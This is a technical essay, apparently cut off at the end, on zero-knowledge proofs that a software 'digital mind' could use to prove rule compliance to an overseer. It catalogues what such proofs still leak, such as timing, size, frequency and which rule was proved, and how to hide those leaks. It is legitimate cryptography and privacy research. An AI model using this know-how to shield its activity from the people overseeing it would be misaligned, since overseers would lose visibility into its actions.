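# What zero-knowledge compliance proofs still reveal about a digital mind, and what hiding it would cost

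## What a compliance proof hides and what the overseer still sees

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim about secret data is true without showing them the data. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, and it has since been used in practice, notably in cryptocurrencies that hide who paid whom. In the usual example, a customer buying an age-restricted product has a birth certificate with an official digital signature, and proves to the shop that the birth date on it is at least 18 years ago without revealing the date.

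ZKProof (2022), a standards initiative of cryptographers and industry practitioners, lists regulatory compliance among the main applications of zero-knowledge proofs. An auditor can obtain proof that a process meets its requirements without learning how the company met them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI with a framework that lets a company prove, for instance, that an approved model produced a given output from approved data. The auditor then judges whether this satisfies the law. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026), the AI system itself has to supply the proof.

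A digital mind, meaning a mind that runs as software, could face the same kind of demand indefinitely. (Whether any present AI system is such a mind remains an open question.) An authority, the overseer, would require the mind to prove repeatedly that its computation had obeyed certain rules, and would accept zero-knowledge proofs so that the computation itself stayed private. No such regime exists. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full zero-knowledge auditing for cases where an auditor asks for a proof on a particular occasion, which is far less often than the hundred proofs a day that a permanent regime might require. Evidence on what a permanent regime would reveal has to come from elsewhere. Some comes from private cryptocurrencies, and the rest comes from the definition of zero knowledge, which applies to any computation.

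### How a compliance proof works

Each compliance proof covers one stretch of the mind's computation, called an episode. A program called the prover, run by the mind or on its behalf, keeps a complete record of the episode. This record is the witness, the secret data that makes the claim true. The prover uses it to compute a commitment, a short string that does not reveal the record. Once the overseer has this string, the prover cannot substitute a different record.

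The rule has to become a yes-or-no test on the record, called a predicate. "The episode sent no data to an address outside the approved list" is easy to convert, but "The episode was harmless" is not. Even easy rules take some care. ZKProof writes the age rule so that it is met if the current year exceeds the birth year by more than 18, or by exactly 18 and the current month is later than the birth month, or by exactly 18 in the same month and the day of birth has been reached. Software then compiles the test into a long series of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, the form that proof systems can handle. For steps inside a neural network that do not fit this form, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a precomputed table.

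The commitment, the predicate and any limit on size together make up the statement, which is the public claim that there is a record that matches the commitment, satisfies the predicate and takes no more than a given number of steps. Scaramuzza and colleagues write it as C(x, w) = y, where C is the compiled predicate, x the public input, w the witness and y the public result, here "yes".

To build the proof, the prover encodes the record as a polynomial, commits to it and answers questions about its value at a few points. A record that follows the rule passes (completeness), and one that breaks it almost certainly fails (soundness). Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, explain why a few points are enough with a comparison from the journalist Mordechai Rorvig. A million people have dinner together, and one of them wants to check the bill. That person could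 add up every line, but the bill can always be rewritten so that it can be checked with a few lookups.

In many systems the prover generates the questions itself by hashing what it has committed to so far, so the whole exchange becomes a single message. The overseer runs a short check, accepts or rejects, and files the message. If the checking key is public, anyone who later gets a copy can run the same check.

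A commitment ties the prover to a record but does not show that the record matches what the mind really did. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which the software behaved one way under test and another way on the road. A cautious overseer would therefore want each record to begin in exactly the state where the previous one ended. This would prevent one way of cheating, but it would also link each proof to the one before it, so that all the proofs of one mind form a chain.

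Rules that depend on outside judgment, such as a rule that a human reviewer must find the episode acceptable, cause a different problem. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, in general, no zero-knowledge protocol can verify computations that rely on such judgments, because the overseer has to put the question to the reviewer to confirm the answer, and the question may contain the secret. They avoid this by having the reviewer sign each answer, so that the prover can show in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signatures. The reviewer still reads the questions, so a mind under such a rule has at least one human reader, however good the cryptography is.

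### What zero knowledge guarantees

Cryptographers use a thought experiment to define precisely what "the overseer learns nothing more" means. They imagine a second program, the simulator, which receives the statement but not the witness and must produce something that looks like a real proof. If no realistic observer can tell its output from the prover's, then the overseer learns nothing from the real proof beyond the truth of the statement, because the overseer could have run the simulator instead.

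ZKProof sets this out as a game. A hidden coin toss decides whether the attacker will face the real prover or the simulator. The attacker picks a statement and a witness, receives a proof from whichever of the two the coin selected, and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is

|Pr[the guess is right] − 1/2|,

and the system is zero knowledge if no efficient attacker has a significant advantage. In the strongest version, perfect zero knowledge, the advantage is exactly 0 for every attacker. The attacker chose the witness and so knows it already, and even this does not help.

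The simulator can produce convincing proofs without a witness, and a cheating prover cannot, because the simulator has a power that no real prover has. Richardson and Kilian (1999), in *On the Concurrent Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give a protocol that illustrates this. The verifier, the party that checks the proof, first commits to m random numbers of q bits each and then reveals them one at a time. Before each reveal, the prover commits to a guess at the number. At the end, the prover shows that either the original claim is true or one of the guesses was right, without showing which. A real prover has a chance of at most m × 2^(−q) of guessing right, which is negligible when q is large. The simulator, however, can see a number, rewind the verifier to the moment before the guess, and guess correctly. In one-message systems, the simulator instead uses a trapdoor, a secret planted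 in the simulated setup.

### What the definition leaves out

The simulator receives the claim being proved, so the zero-knowledge guarantee cannot cover anything in it. Chiesa and colleagues write that the verifier learns nothing "beyond what the claim itself reveals". If the claim includes the rule, a limit on the episode's length and the name of the mind, the overseer learns all three, and the proof is still perfectly zero knowledge.

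The guarantee also does not hide that a proof took place, since both branches of the game produce one. The game ends at once if the attacker picks a witness that fails the rule, so the definition does not cover a mind that cannot comply and whose proof therefore comes late, fails or never comes.

The formal definition of what the verifier sees also leaves out time. Chiesa and colleagues define the verifier's "view" as its input, its random choices, the messages it received and the answers to any outside queries it made. A simulator can therefore pass the test even if it takes a second to imitate a proof that took an hour. Richardson and Kilian consider attacks on the order of messages but explicitly leave out attacks that exploit the prover's response time, and they call defences against those "orthogonal" to their work.

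The length of a proof is part of the verifier's view, so a simulator that knows only the statement has to get the length right as well. In a true zero-knowledge system, the length can therefore depend only on the statement and on chance. (Some deployed systems run without the zero-knowledge property, and this reasoning does not apply to them.) But the statement may include a size limit, and a prover that chooses a tight limit for each episode reveals the episode's rough length. Proof sizes also differ between systems. The shortest known proofs, according to ZKProof, are a few elements of an algebraic group. Other families produce longer proofs, whose length usually grows with the size of the computation.

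All this concerns a single proof. A regime that runs for years would need a stronger property, multi-theorem zero knowledge, which ZKProof describes for an attacker who sees proofs of many statements. Dwork, Naor and Sahai warn in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* that when one prover runs many interactive proofs at the same time, the runs taken together may leak information. ZKProof notes that one-message proofs greatly reduce this danger. But multi-theorem zero knowledge still gives the simulator every statement, so it doesn't stop an overseer from comparing the statements.

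The details that remain visible (time, duration, size, frequency, predicate and sender) are called metadata. A side channel is an observable effect of running the prover, such as its running time, that depends on the witness.

### Three observers

How much of this an overseer gets depends on where the overseer stands.

A proof recipient receives the messages with their statements and can record when each arrives. Users of private cryptocurrencies already face observers like this. The proofs hide who sent and received a payment, but the fact and time of the payment stay on the public record, and ZKProof lists re-identifying individual users from that record as a possible attack. A recipient who also knows when the prover started work, perhaps because the recipient sent the request, can calculate the proving time.

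The time it takes to produce a proof can reveal secret information. Stanford University's *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* reports that in the cryptocurrency Zcash, proving time correlated strongly with the hidden payment amount, though an outsider would have had trouble measuring that time. In an audit of Penumbra, another private currency, Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation* records proving times of 341 and 334 milliseconds, depending on whether the secret amount was zero, and rates the likelihood of the problem as low. Payments all have much the same form, but a digital mind's episodes could differ in length by a factor of a thousand, so their proving times could vary far more.

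A network watcher between the mind and whoever receives the proofs can see the times, approximate lengths and addresses of messages, even though encryption hides their contents. *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2020) describes attacks on Zcash and Monero by someone who could also send traffic into the network. A wallet did slightly different work when it was the payee of a transaction, and this affected the network node it was connected to in a way that a remote attacker could detect. The attacker could then link all payments to one user. The developers have since fixed these flaws. The case applies only partly to compliance proofs, since the leak came from the receiving side and not from a prover, but it shows that a privacy system can fail while its proofs remain sound.

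A hardware operator runs the machines on which the mind computes, and in the worst case can read the mind's memory without needing the proofs. Pandey, in *Achieving Constant Round Leakage Resilient Zero Knowledge*, points out that the ordinary definition of zero knowledge assumes that the prover's internal state stays hidden, and that side channels may break this assumption. Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, studied an attacker with much less access, who only shares a processor with the prover. Data in the processor's nearest cache arrives within three to five clock cycles, while data from main memory can take 300. By timing its own reads, the attacker can work out which entries the prover has just used, and from these recover parts of the witness. The paper also found that code without such timing variations need not be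 much slower.

One organisation may hold several of these positions. For example, a cloud company might both host the mind and collect the proofs. The table lists what each position exposes.

| Channel | What the observer can record | Why zero knowledge does not cover it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of arrival | The moment each proof comes in | The definition has no clock | All three |
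| Proving time | The delay between the start of proving and the finished proof | Running time is not part of the view | The hardware operator; the others if they know the starting moment |
| Proof size | The length of the message | Length may follow a size limit in the statement | All three, the network watcher approximately |
| Frequency | The number of proofs per hour or day | The definition concerns the content of proofs, not their number | All three |
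| Predicate | Which rule the proof concerns | It is part of the statement | The recipient and the hardware operator; the network watcher if messages are unencrypted or differ by rule |
| Missing or failed proofs | Gaps, delays and rejections | The definition starts from a valid witness | The recipient and the hardware operator; the network watcher sees the gaps |
| Links between proofs of one mind | A shared name, address or chain of commitments | Anyone who holds the statements can compare them | The recipient and the hardware operator; the network watcher through addresses |

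### A running example

A hypothetical mind goes through 100 episodes a day. Each lasts between 1 and 1,024 units, with a mean of 100. A unit is 100 tokens, the small pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that today's language models read and write. The mind thus processes a million tokens a day. Each episode falls under one of 16 rule sets. One might apply to work with medical records, another to conversation with children, and another to time when the mind has no task. These figures are invented for illustration.

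A proof falls due every 14.4 minutes on average. The mean episode length is 100 units, but it would be about 512 if all 1,024 lengths were equally frequent, so short episodes must be common. More than half of the episodes must be shorter than 200 units.

Suppose the mind finishes a 700-unit episode at 02:10 under rule set 9, the statement gives an upper limit of 1,024 units, and proving takes 20 minutes. At 02:30 the overseer receives a valid proof that hides all 70,000 tokens. The overseer logs the mind's name, the time 02:30, rule set 9, the limit of 1,024 units, the length of the message, the result "valid" and a pointer to the previous proof. A persistent overseer, one that keeps every record for years, has 36,500 such entries after the first year and can sort them by hour, rule set or size.

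## Check what the statement itself gives away, and hide which rule was proved

In the log entry for 02:30, rule set 9 and the limit of 1,024 units both come from the statement. A designer can find leaks like these before anyone builds a prover. Zero knowledge makes two records indistinguishable only if both are witnesses for the same statement. The designer should pick two episodes that the overseer must not be able to tell apart, such as one with medical records and one without, and write out the statement for each. If the statements differ, the overseer can tell the episodes apart, whatever proof system the regime uses.

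A limit of 1,024 units reveals nothing if every episode gets it. If the prover instead chooses the smallest power of two that fits the episode, the same limit reveals that it had more than 512 units.

### Limits on length and loops

Proof systems need limits because a circuit, the compiled form of a rule, has a fixed size. It cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, so the compiler has to write out every repetition in advance, and the prover and overseer have to agree on how many there are.

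In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) compare what several systems disclose in this way. Their software, also called Cheesecloth, lets a security researcher prove knowledge of an input that triggers a flaw in a public program without revealing the input or the execution path. Cheesecloth and its predecessor TinyRAM publish a limit on the total number of steps. Pantry and Buffet publish a limit for every loop, while vRAM publishes every instruction the program ran, though not the data it worked on. Cuéllar and colleagues note that a verifier could easily use that list of instructions to find the flawed part of the program.

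Loop limits could reveal a lot about what a digital mind did. Suppose the check for rule set 9 contains one loop that runs once for each message the mind sent and another that runs once for each file it opened. Tight limits of 3 and 40 would show the overseer that the mind opened many files but sent few messages during the episode. A list of instructions would also reveal the order in which it did these things.

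Designers accept such disclosures because they reduce the computation a proof needs. If the verifier knows which instruction ran at a given step, the circuit for that step only has to handle that instruction. Otherwise it has to handle every kind of instruction, of which Cheesecloth's simulated processor has 27. Cheesecloth gets part of the saving without disclosing the execution path. It builds small circuits for stretches of code that run straight through, and a routing network hides the order in which the prover uses them. It sets the number of copies of each circuit by analysing the public program, not the secret run. If an execution needs more copies than the analysis predicted, larger general-purpose circuits handle the rest.

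A regime for digital minds could follow the same principle and calculate every limit from public facts. It could also shorten proofs with another Cheesecloth technique, leaving out whatever happens before the first secret input arrives, since both sides can run that part themselves. For the encryption library OpenSSL, this cut the proof from 25 million steps to 1.3 million. A mind's start-up routine might also be left out if it is the same in every episode.

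Other shortcuts are riskier. Cheesecloth can handle programs with features it does not support if the prover discloses that the secret run never used them. Cuéllar and colleagues warn provers not to reveal too much this way. If a mind could make a proof easier to produce by declaring that an episode involved no network access, either making or omitting that declaration would reveal a little about its activity. They call for a formal framework to analyse leaks through the statement, but leave it to future work.

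### Rules that describe the secret too closely

The compliance proofs described so far each cover one episode. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) prove that a secret system obeys a rule in every possible run. One of their examples is a program that opens a network connection and must never wait forever for a reply.

Their method publishes the rule together with a certificate, which assigns a whole number to each pair of a system state and a state of a small automaton that detects violations. The number may never rise, and it must fall at every step that counts towards a violation. A violation would take infinitely many such steps, and a whole number cannot fall forever, so the system never violates the rule. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the number meets both conditions at every step of the secret system.

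Anyone who reads the certificate therefore learns which moves the system cannot make. For example, a simplified process might have three states numbered 2, 1 and 0, and its number must fall at each step until it stops at 0. This rules out three of the six possible moves between different states. If the public rule also requires the process to visit all three states, the only possible path is from 2 to 1 to 0, so the reader learns the secret.

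Berrang and colleagues warn that in the extreme case where the public rule or the certificate fits only one system, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. They make the user responsible for choosing a safe rule and certificate, and say that a systematic method for doing so is an open problem.

Proving compliance with a rule about a mind's inner states would be especially revealing. Suppose a rule requires the mind to return to a stable state within 50 steps of any disturbance. A public certificate for this rule would sort the mind's possible states by their distance from stability, and that sorting would apply to every episode. A general-purpose proof system could move the certificate into the witness, which is the proof's private input, but the circuit would then have to check the certificate, and the rule itself would still be public.

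### Answers that imply other answers

A statement that looks harmless can also become revealing when the overseer combines it with background knowledge. *ZKSBOM* (Sorger, Ron and colleagues, 2026) measured this for lists of software components. Regulators increasingly require manufacturers to keep these lists, but manufacturers prefer not to show them to customers because an attacker could search them for weak points. With ZKSBOM, a customer asks whether a product contains a component with a known flaw and gets a zero-knowledge proof of the answer.

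The proof discloses nothing else about the list. But public directories show which components need which others, so a customer who learns that one component is present can infer more. Sorger and colleagues took up to 10,000 of the most used components from each of four software ecosystems, installed each in an empty project and counted what came with it. In npm, the directory for JavaScript, a component brings 13.78 others on average. It also has on average 0.24 companions, components that it is only ever used alongside, and each of these brings its own dependencies. One "yes" therefore reveals about

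13.78 + 0.24 × (1 + 13.78) ≈ 17

further components. In Cargo, the directory for the language Rust, the figure is 120. A "no" reveals far less, between 0.42 and 1.21 further components that the product does not contain.

These figures are upper bounds, because the calculation assumes the customer knows exactly how often people use each component, and real products use versions that are hard to identify. Proofs about earlier versions of the same product reduce this uncertainty. Sorger and colleagues attribute the leak to the question rather than their cryptography, since any truthful answer would have the same effect.

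Nobody has measured how strongly a digital mind's activities imply one another, and the numbers for software do not carry over. But a "yes" probably still reveals more than a "no", because unusual activities tend to bring others with them. A mind that handles medical records has probably also communicated with a clinic and used a medical reference work. A rule can be worded so that proving compliance does not reveal such activities. Proving that "The mind handled medical records and logged each access" reveals the work, whereas "The mind opened no medical record without logging it" is just as strict but is also true of an episode spent playing chess.

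### Hiding which rule applied

Careful wording does not help if the overseer applies the medical rule only to episodes with medical records. The label "rule set 9" on a proof then reveals that the episode involved such records. Blockchains that keep data private but leave programs visible already have this problem. *VeriZexe* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a trade's program reveals which types of asset changed hands. The operators who process transactions could use this to block assets they dislike, and analysts could match it with information from other sources. Hiding which program ran is called function privacy.

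The simplest way to hide which rule was proved is to prove all 16 rule sets for every episode. If each has the form "the mind did not do X without Y", all of them hold for any law-abiding episode, and the statement never changes. Any proof system can do this, but it takes a lot of computation. *zkStruDul* (2025) explains that when a program's path depends on hidden data, the circuit has to include every branch the program could have taken, and the prover has to do the work for all of them.

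If 16 rule sets each take the same amount of work to prove, hiding which one was proved multiplies the prover's work by up to 16. The exact factor depends on the share f of the original work that is specific to the rule, since the prover has to open the commitment and link the episode to the previous one only once. The factor is 1 + 15f, which is 16 for f = 1, 8.5 for f = 0.5 and 2.5 for f = 0.1.

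In the running example, proving took 20 minutes for 700 units. If proving time is proportional to length, the mind's 10,000 units a day take about 4.8 hours to prove with the rule visible. If hiding the rule multiplies proving time by 16, they take 76 hours, so the mind would need at least four provers running day and night.

#### A universal circuit

A universal circuit takes the description of a rule as part of its secret input and applies that rule to the record, much as a computer runs whatever program a user loads. The statement then becomes "the record satisfies some rule". The prover could load a rule that accepts everything, so the prover also has to show that the rule is on an approved list.

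*Batchman and Robin* (Yang, Heath and colleagues, 2023) outlines a way to do this. Both sides first compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved rule. For each episode, the prover then shows that the hash of the loaded rule is one of these. With B rules of size up to |C|, the first proof takes about B × |C| work and each later one only about B + |C|, ignoring logarithmic factors. But Yang and colleagues consider the method impractical, because universal circuits require a lot of work and the prover must also compute the hash inside the proof.

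A simulated processor like Cheesecloth's can serve as a universal circuit if the program it runs is part of the secret input. It has the overhead described above, since each step must be able to handle any instruction. Its advantage is that the authority can add a new rule to the list without changing the circuit.

#### A disjunction

A disjunction is a statement of the form "one of these 16 rule sets applied to the episode, and the episode met it". Without the condition that the rule set applied, a mind that had mishandled medical records could prove that it had met the rules for idle time. Each branch therefore has to begin by testing, on the committed record, whether its rule set applied.

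A straightforward disjunction costs as much as proving all the rules. Yang and colleagues' 2023 protocol, Batchman, avoids this when the prover handles many episodes together. The prover first commits to its data. The verifier then sends a random number, which both sides use to compress each rule's circuit into a short fingerprint by simple additions and multiplications. The prover shows that it used a circuit with one of the 16 fingerprints, without showing which. For R episodes, the prover's work grows with

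R × B + R × |C| + B × |C|

where earlier protocols needed R × B × |C|. Take one day of the example, with R = 100, B = 16 and a million multiplications per rule set. The older formula gives 1.6 billion operations and the new one 116 million, only 16 percent more than if the prover had named the rule each time.

But the formula leaves out large constant factors. With 400 rules and 400 repetitions, it predicts a 200-fold gain over proving every branch, while Yang and colleagues measured a gain of up to 70-fold over one protocol that does so. *Tight ZK CPU* (Yang, Heath and colleagues, 2024), whose system builds on Batchman, reports a more direct measurement, in which hiding the path took six to seven times as much work as revealing it. If this ratio holds for a compliance regime, an efficient disjunction of 16 equal rule sets would take less than half as much work as proving them all. With five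 rule sets, proving them all would take less work.

The 2024 system, *Tight ZK CPU*, also removes a limitation of Batchman, where every episode takes as much work to prove as the largest rule would. The prover's work now depends only on the rule it used, which made the system 5 to 18 times faster when branches differed in size. However, the verifier learns the total number of multiplications, which can reveal which rules were used. Suppose three rules need 3, 5 and 11 million multiplications. The total for a single episode then identifies its rule. If two episodes are proved together, all six possible totals are still different, so a total of 14 million can only mean one episode of 3 million and one of 11 million. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding dummy multiplications to disguise the total, which loses some of the speedup.

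Other systems in which the proving work depends only on the code that actually runs have the same problem. *Ceno* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual machine whose verifier reconstructs a program's execution partly from how often each segment ran. An additional proof can replace this step.

Both of Yang and colleagues' implementations have another drawback in a system where proofs are filed, because the overseer has to take part in a live exchange with the prover and the messages are long. At the speeds measured for *Tight ZK CPU* over a simulated long-distance connection, proving a rule with a million multiplications would take about ten seconds and up to 102 megabytes of messages.

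#### A committed rule and an outer proof

Zexe, a design for private blockchains, hides the rule by putting one proof inside another. Xiong and colleagues explain the steps and improve on them in their own version, VeriZexe. The prover first makes an ordinary proof that the data satisfies the rule. Checking this inner proof requires the verification key for that particular rule, and that key would reveal the rule. So the prover keeps the inner proof and the key hidden as part of the witness, and makes an outer proof of the claim "I have an inner proof and a verification key, and the proof passes the check with that key". The verifier sees only the outer proof and a commitment to the rule.

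Nomos, a blockchain project that has considered the same method, notes that the prover must also show that the rule belongs to the agreed set and is the one attached to the data in question. A compliance regime for a digital mind would need both checks, and the committed record would have to determine which rule set applies, for the same reason as in a disjunction. The prover could show membership in the approved list with a hash tree, which combines the hashes of the rules in pairs until one remains. For 16 rules, showing membership takes four hashes inside the proof. The commitment to the rule also has to contain fresh randomness each time, or the overseer could group the episodes that share a rule without knowing what the rule was.

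Xiong and colleagues give the costs for a transaction with two inputs and two outputs:

| System | Time to create | Memory | Time to check | Proof size | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zexe | 14.3 seconds | 6.56 GB | 15 milliseconds | 0.48 KB | Separate for each application |
| Earlier version with a universal setup | 151.4 seconds | 22.81 GB | 15 milliseconds | 0.48 KB | One for all |
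| VeriZexe | 16.9 seconds | 6.61 GB | 18 milliseconds | 4.14 KB | One for all |

The setup is a procedure that creates the system's public parameters, and it can leave behind a secret that would let someone forge proofs. The original Zexe would need another setup for each new rule, so the setup matters for a regime whose rules change.

VeriZexe gets much of its speed by moving a heavy computation out of the outer proof. The prover hands two intermediate values to the verifier, who finishes the check. Unmasked, these values could reveal something about the hidden rule, so the prover first masks them with a random factor. A system that copied the speed-up without the mask would reopen the leak. All rules in VeriZexe also have the same maximum size, and a compliance regime would need a similar limit.

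The time needed for the outer proof does not grow with the number of rules on the list, which makes the method attractive for long episodes. If it added 17 seconds to each of the mind's 100 daily proofs, the total would be about 28 minutes, or 10 percent of the 4.8 hours that proving already takes. This percentage is only a rough guide, because the 4.8 hours come from an invented example and the 17 seconds from a payment system. But an increase of 10 percent is so much smaller than a factor of 6 or 16 that an outer proof is the first option to examine when there are many rules. For very short episodes, the 17 seconds could exceed the time taken by the original proof, and a few rules that are quick to prove would be easier to prove together.

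None of these methods helps if the overseer can demand proofs of any predicate it likes, because it can then recover what each single proof hides by choosing a series of predicates well. The list of permitted predicates therefore has to be fixed in advance.

### Rules that need an outside judgement

All four methods assume that a circuit can express the rule, which is not possible when the rule depends on an outside source such as a human reviewer. Chiesa and colleagues call such a source an oracle, a function f that a computation can question but not look inside. The claim to be proved is that there is a secret w for which the check D, with access to f, accepts:

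D^f(x, w) = 1,

where x is the public input. Their theorem that zero knowledge is impossible for some of these claims holds in the random oracle model, in which every answer is random, independent of the others and fixed from then on.

The proof uses a table with 2^m rows and m columns. For a digital mind, each row could stand for a possible record of an episode and each column for a question about it. An entry of 0 means the reviewer has no objection. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the witness is that row's label. Each row is all zeros with probability 2^(−m), so the chance that the table has no such row is about 1/e, or 37 percent.

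Suppose the table has none, so the claim is false. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that all its entries are zero, runs the honest prover's program on this altered table, and sends the resulting messages to the verifier. A verifier who never looks at the chosen row in the real table sees exactly what it would see if the altered table were real. It has to reject the real table but would have to accept the altered one, for which the claim is true. To get both cases right, the verifier has to look up the chosen row, and for that it has to know the row's label, which is the secret.

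The argument holds however long the verifier works, so a more patient overseer would not help. It also rules out witness hiding, a weaker guarantee than zero knowledge, under which the verifier may learn part of the secret but cannot recover a complete witness.

Adding a second AI system to argue against the first, an approach to oversight called debate, doesn't help either. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the first knows it, the opponent and the judge can pool what they see, which puts them in the same position as the single verifier in the theorem.

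Many practical rules could still have private proofs despite the theorem. It shows only that some judgement-based checks have none, and it assumes the reviewer's answers follow no pattern, whereas a human reviewer is partly predictable. A question that contains nothing secret can go to the reviewer openly. An authority could also replace the reviewer with a published classifier, a program that sorts records into acceptable and unacceptable. The prover can run the classifier inside the proof, which makes the rule an ordinary predicate again, but the mind is then subject to the classifier's mistakes.

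When the check needs a real judgement, the reviewer's signatures restore zero knowledge. Each signature covers the question as well as the answer, so sending the signed pairs to the overseer would disclose the record. The prover therefore keeps the pairs in the witness. It proves that it has a record and a list of signed answers that make the check accept, and that every signature is valid under the reviewer's public key. The published protocol takes 2λ + 1 rounds, where λ is the security level, or 257 rounds at a common level of 128. Chiesa and colleagues kept it simple to show that the method works, and they expect modern proof systems to make it efficient.

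The signer must be trusted to sign only genuine answers, guard its signing key and keep the questions secret. When a program gives the answers, secure hardware can sign them, so no person needs to read the questions. A human reviewer has to read the questions to answer them, so the reviewer should at least not work for the overseer.

The reviewer's public key is also part of the statement. If one reviewer handles medical cases and another handles conversations with children, the key reveals the subject of the episode even though the questions are hidden. To prevent this, all reviewers could share one key, or the prover could move the key into the witness and prove that it is on an approved list. A network watcher might still notice the mind contacting the medical reviewer at 02:10, so questions for all reviewers would also need to go through a common address.

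## Test whether the prover gives away the hidden data

Even when every episode has the same statement, the software that makes the proofs can leak the record. A designer can run four checks on this software, starting with the proof system, because precautions elsewhere won't help if the proofs don't hide the record.

### Confirm that the system is zero-knowledge

A designer who does not want to write circuits by hand can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a simulated processor, like Cheesecloth's, that runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. Despite the name, many zkVMs do not fully hide what they computed, since most of their users only want a short proof that a long computation is correct. In an article on zkVM flaws, the security firm OtterSec (2026) describes some of the products it covers as "verifiable-computing systems rather than full zero-knowledge systems".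 Vac's *Exploring zkVMs*, an undated survey, lists SP1, Nexus, Jolt and Valida among those that put speed ahead of privacy. The survey is not fully reliable (it mistakes the zkVM Triton for a graphics-chip language of the same name), and these products may have changed, so a designer should ask their developers.

*Chosen-Instance Attack* (Nicolas Mohnblatt, Bain Capital Crypto, 2024) explains how short proofs can reveal a long record. Every proof discloses one or more values of the polynomial that encodes the record, and without zero knowledge these are its true values. Since d + 1 values determine a polynomial of degree d, an attacker who collects enough proofs about the same record can compute all of it. Proofs built on hash functions usually disclose between 20 and 50 values each, so the attacker needs fewer proofs.

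The attacker needs proofs that differ from one another. A prover that uses no randomness returns the same proof for the same statement and record, but any change to the statement produces new questions and so new values. Zellic describes a competition puzzle in which a suspicious website rejects every proof a user submits. After each rejection, the user picks a new random number, which changes the public part of the claim, and tries again. The solver gets 64 of these proofs to attack, all about the same secret.

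An overseer could do something similar by calling a valid proof faulty and asking for another with a new date. If the record held about a million numbers and each proof disclosed 50 values, the overseer would need about 21,000 proofs to compute the whole record, and requesting that many unnoticed would be hard. If the prover uses no randomness, the overseer can much more easily confirm a guess at the record by running the same prover on it and comparing the results. A single proof would then be enough to recognise an idle episode that always produced the same record.

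As a quick test, the designer can run the prover twice on the same episode with the same statement. If the two proofs are identical, the prover is probably adding no randomness, and the system needs a closer look. If they differ, the prover uses some randomness, but it may not be enough to hide the data.

#### How much randomness is enough

*A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs* (Haböck and Al Kindi, 2024) shows how easily developers get this wrong. STARKs are a family of hash-based proof systems that many zkVMs use. The paper identifies gaps in how the STARK-based systems Plonky2, RISC Zero and Triton VM handled zero knowledge, and in an earlier summary of the subject by Haböck himself.

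In a STARK, the numbers in the record are the values of a polynomial w at a fixed set of points. To hide them, the prover replaces w with

ŵ(X) = w(X) + r(X) × v(X),

where v is a polynomial that equals zero at every one of those points, and r is a random polynomial with h coefficients. The record stays intact, because the added term vanishes wherever the record is stored. The verifier may only ask about other points, and there the random term disguises the answer.

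Each answer uses up some of the randomness, so h has to be large enough to cover everything the proof discloses. For one common design, Haböck and Al Kindi require

h ≥ 2 × d × (e × m + n) + n.

Here n is the number of ordinary questions, and m is the number of questions about points from a larger number system. Each of those m questions reveals as much as e ordinary ones. The factor 2 arises because the rules compare each row of the record with the next. The factor d is the number of pieces into which the prover splits a second polynomial, calculated from the record. With n = 50, m = 1, e = 4 and d = 2, h must be at least 266. A developer who counted one coefficient per question would choose 51, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

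The prover can also leak hidden data when the verifier checks that the polynomial doesn't exceed its allowed length. For this check, the prover repeatedly folds the polynomial into one half as long. The random part shrinks with each fold, and by the last one it may be too small to hide the data from the record. To prevent this, the prover adds a separate random polynomial before folding.

All this takes little extra work. Haböck and Al Kindi estimate that it multiplies the arithmetic by at most about

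1 + 4 / (3 × log₂ N),

where N is the number of rows in the record. For a million rows, this is an increase of about 7 percent. The hashing takes about as long as before if the record has many columns. In the running example, the hiding would add at most 20 minutes to the 4.8 hours of proving a day, so speed is a poor reason to do without it.

#### What RISC Zero repaired

In July 2024 RISC Zero, the company behind the zkVM of the same name, acknowledged in a security advisory about the finding that its system did not provably meet the definition of zero knowledge (RISC Zero, 2024). The company knew of no attack and rated the severity as low, noting that the vast majority of applications depend mainly on proofs being correct and short. A digital mind would belong to the minority that depends on privacy.

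The advisory covers versions up to 1.0.2. RISC Zero's *CHANGELOG* records that version 1.1 added more random noise, and Haböck and Al Kindi report that the developers of all three systems have closed the gaps. But an update cannot repair proofs already in an overseer's archive. The prover and verifier also have to update together, because a version 1.1 verifier does not accept proofs from version 1.0.

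RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* says the company aims for perfect zero knowledge but has not written a mathematical proof that its system achieves it. The company advises users with critical privacy needs to be cautious until it has made further changes, though the page is undated and this advice may be older than version 1.1. The page also describes a leak that designers can avoid by choosing the right settings. The prover splits a long run into segments and proves each one separately, and the resulting proofs reveal how long the run was. A further step, called recursion, merges them into one proof that does not reveal the length.

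Many STARK systems provide zero knowledge only if someone turns it on. A designer should therefore ask for a written proof of zero knowledge that covers the exact version and settings the regime will use.

### Time the prover on different secrets

A system that meets the definition of zero knowledge can still leak hidden data through its running time, because fast code often skips work when a secret value allows it. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson found that proving time in Zcash varied with the hidden transaction amount, although nothing was wrong with the proofs.

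In Zellic's audit of Penumbra, proving took 341.2 milliseconds for a tiny payment and 334.8 milliseconds for a payment of zero. (The audit's summary sentence has this backwards, but the benchmark output is clear.) The margins of error are less than two milliseconds either way, so the ranges do not overlap. The circuit had 34,630 constraints in both cases, so a difference in the circuit cannot explain the gap.

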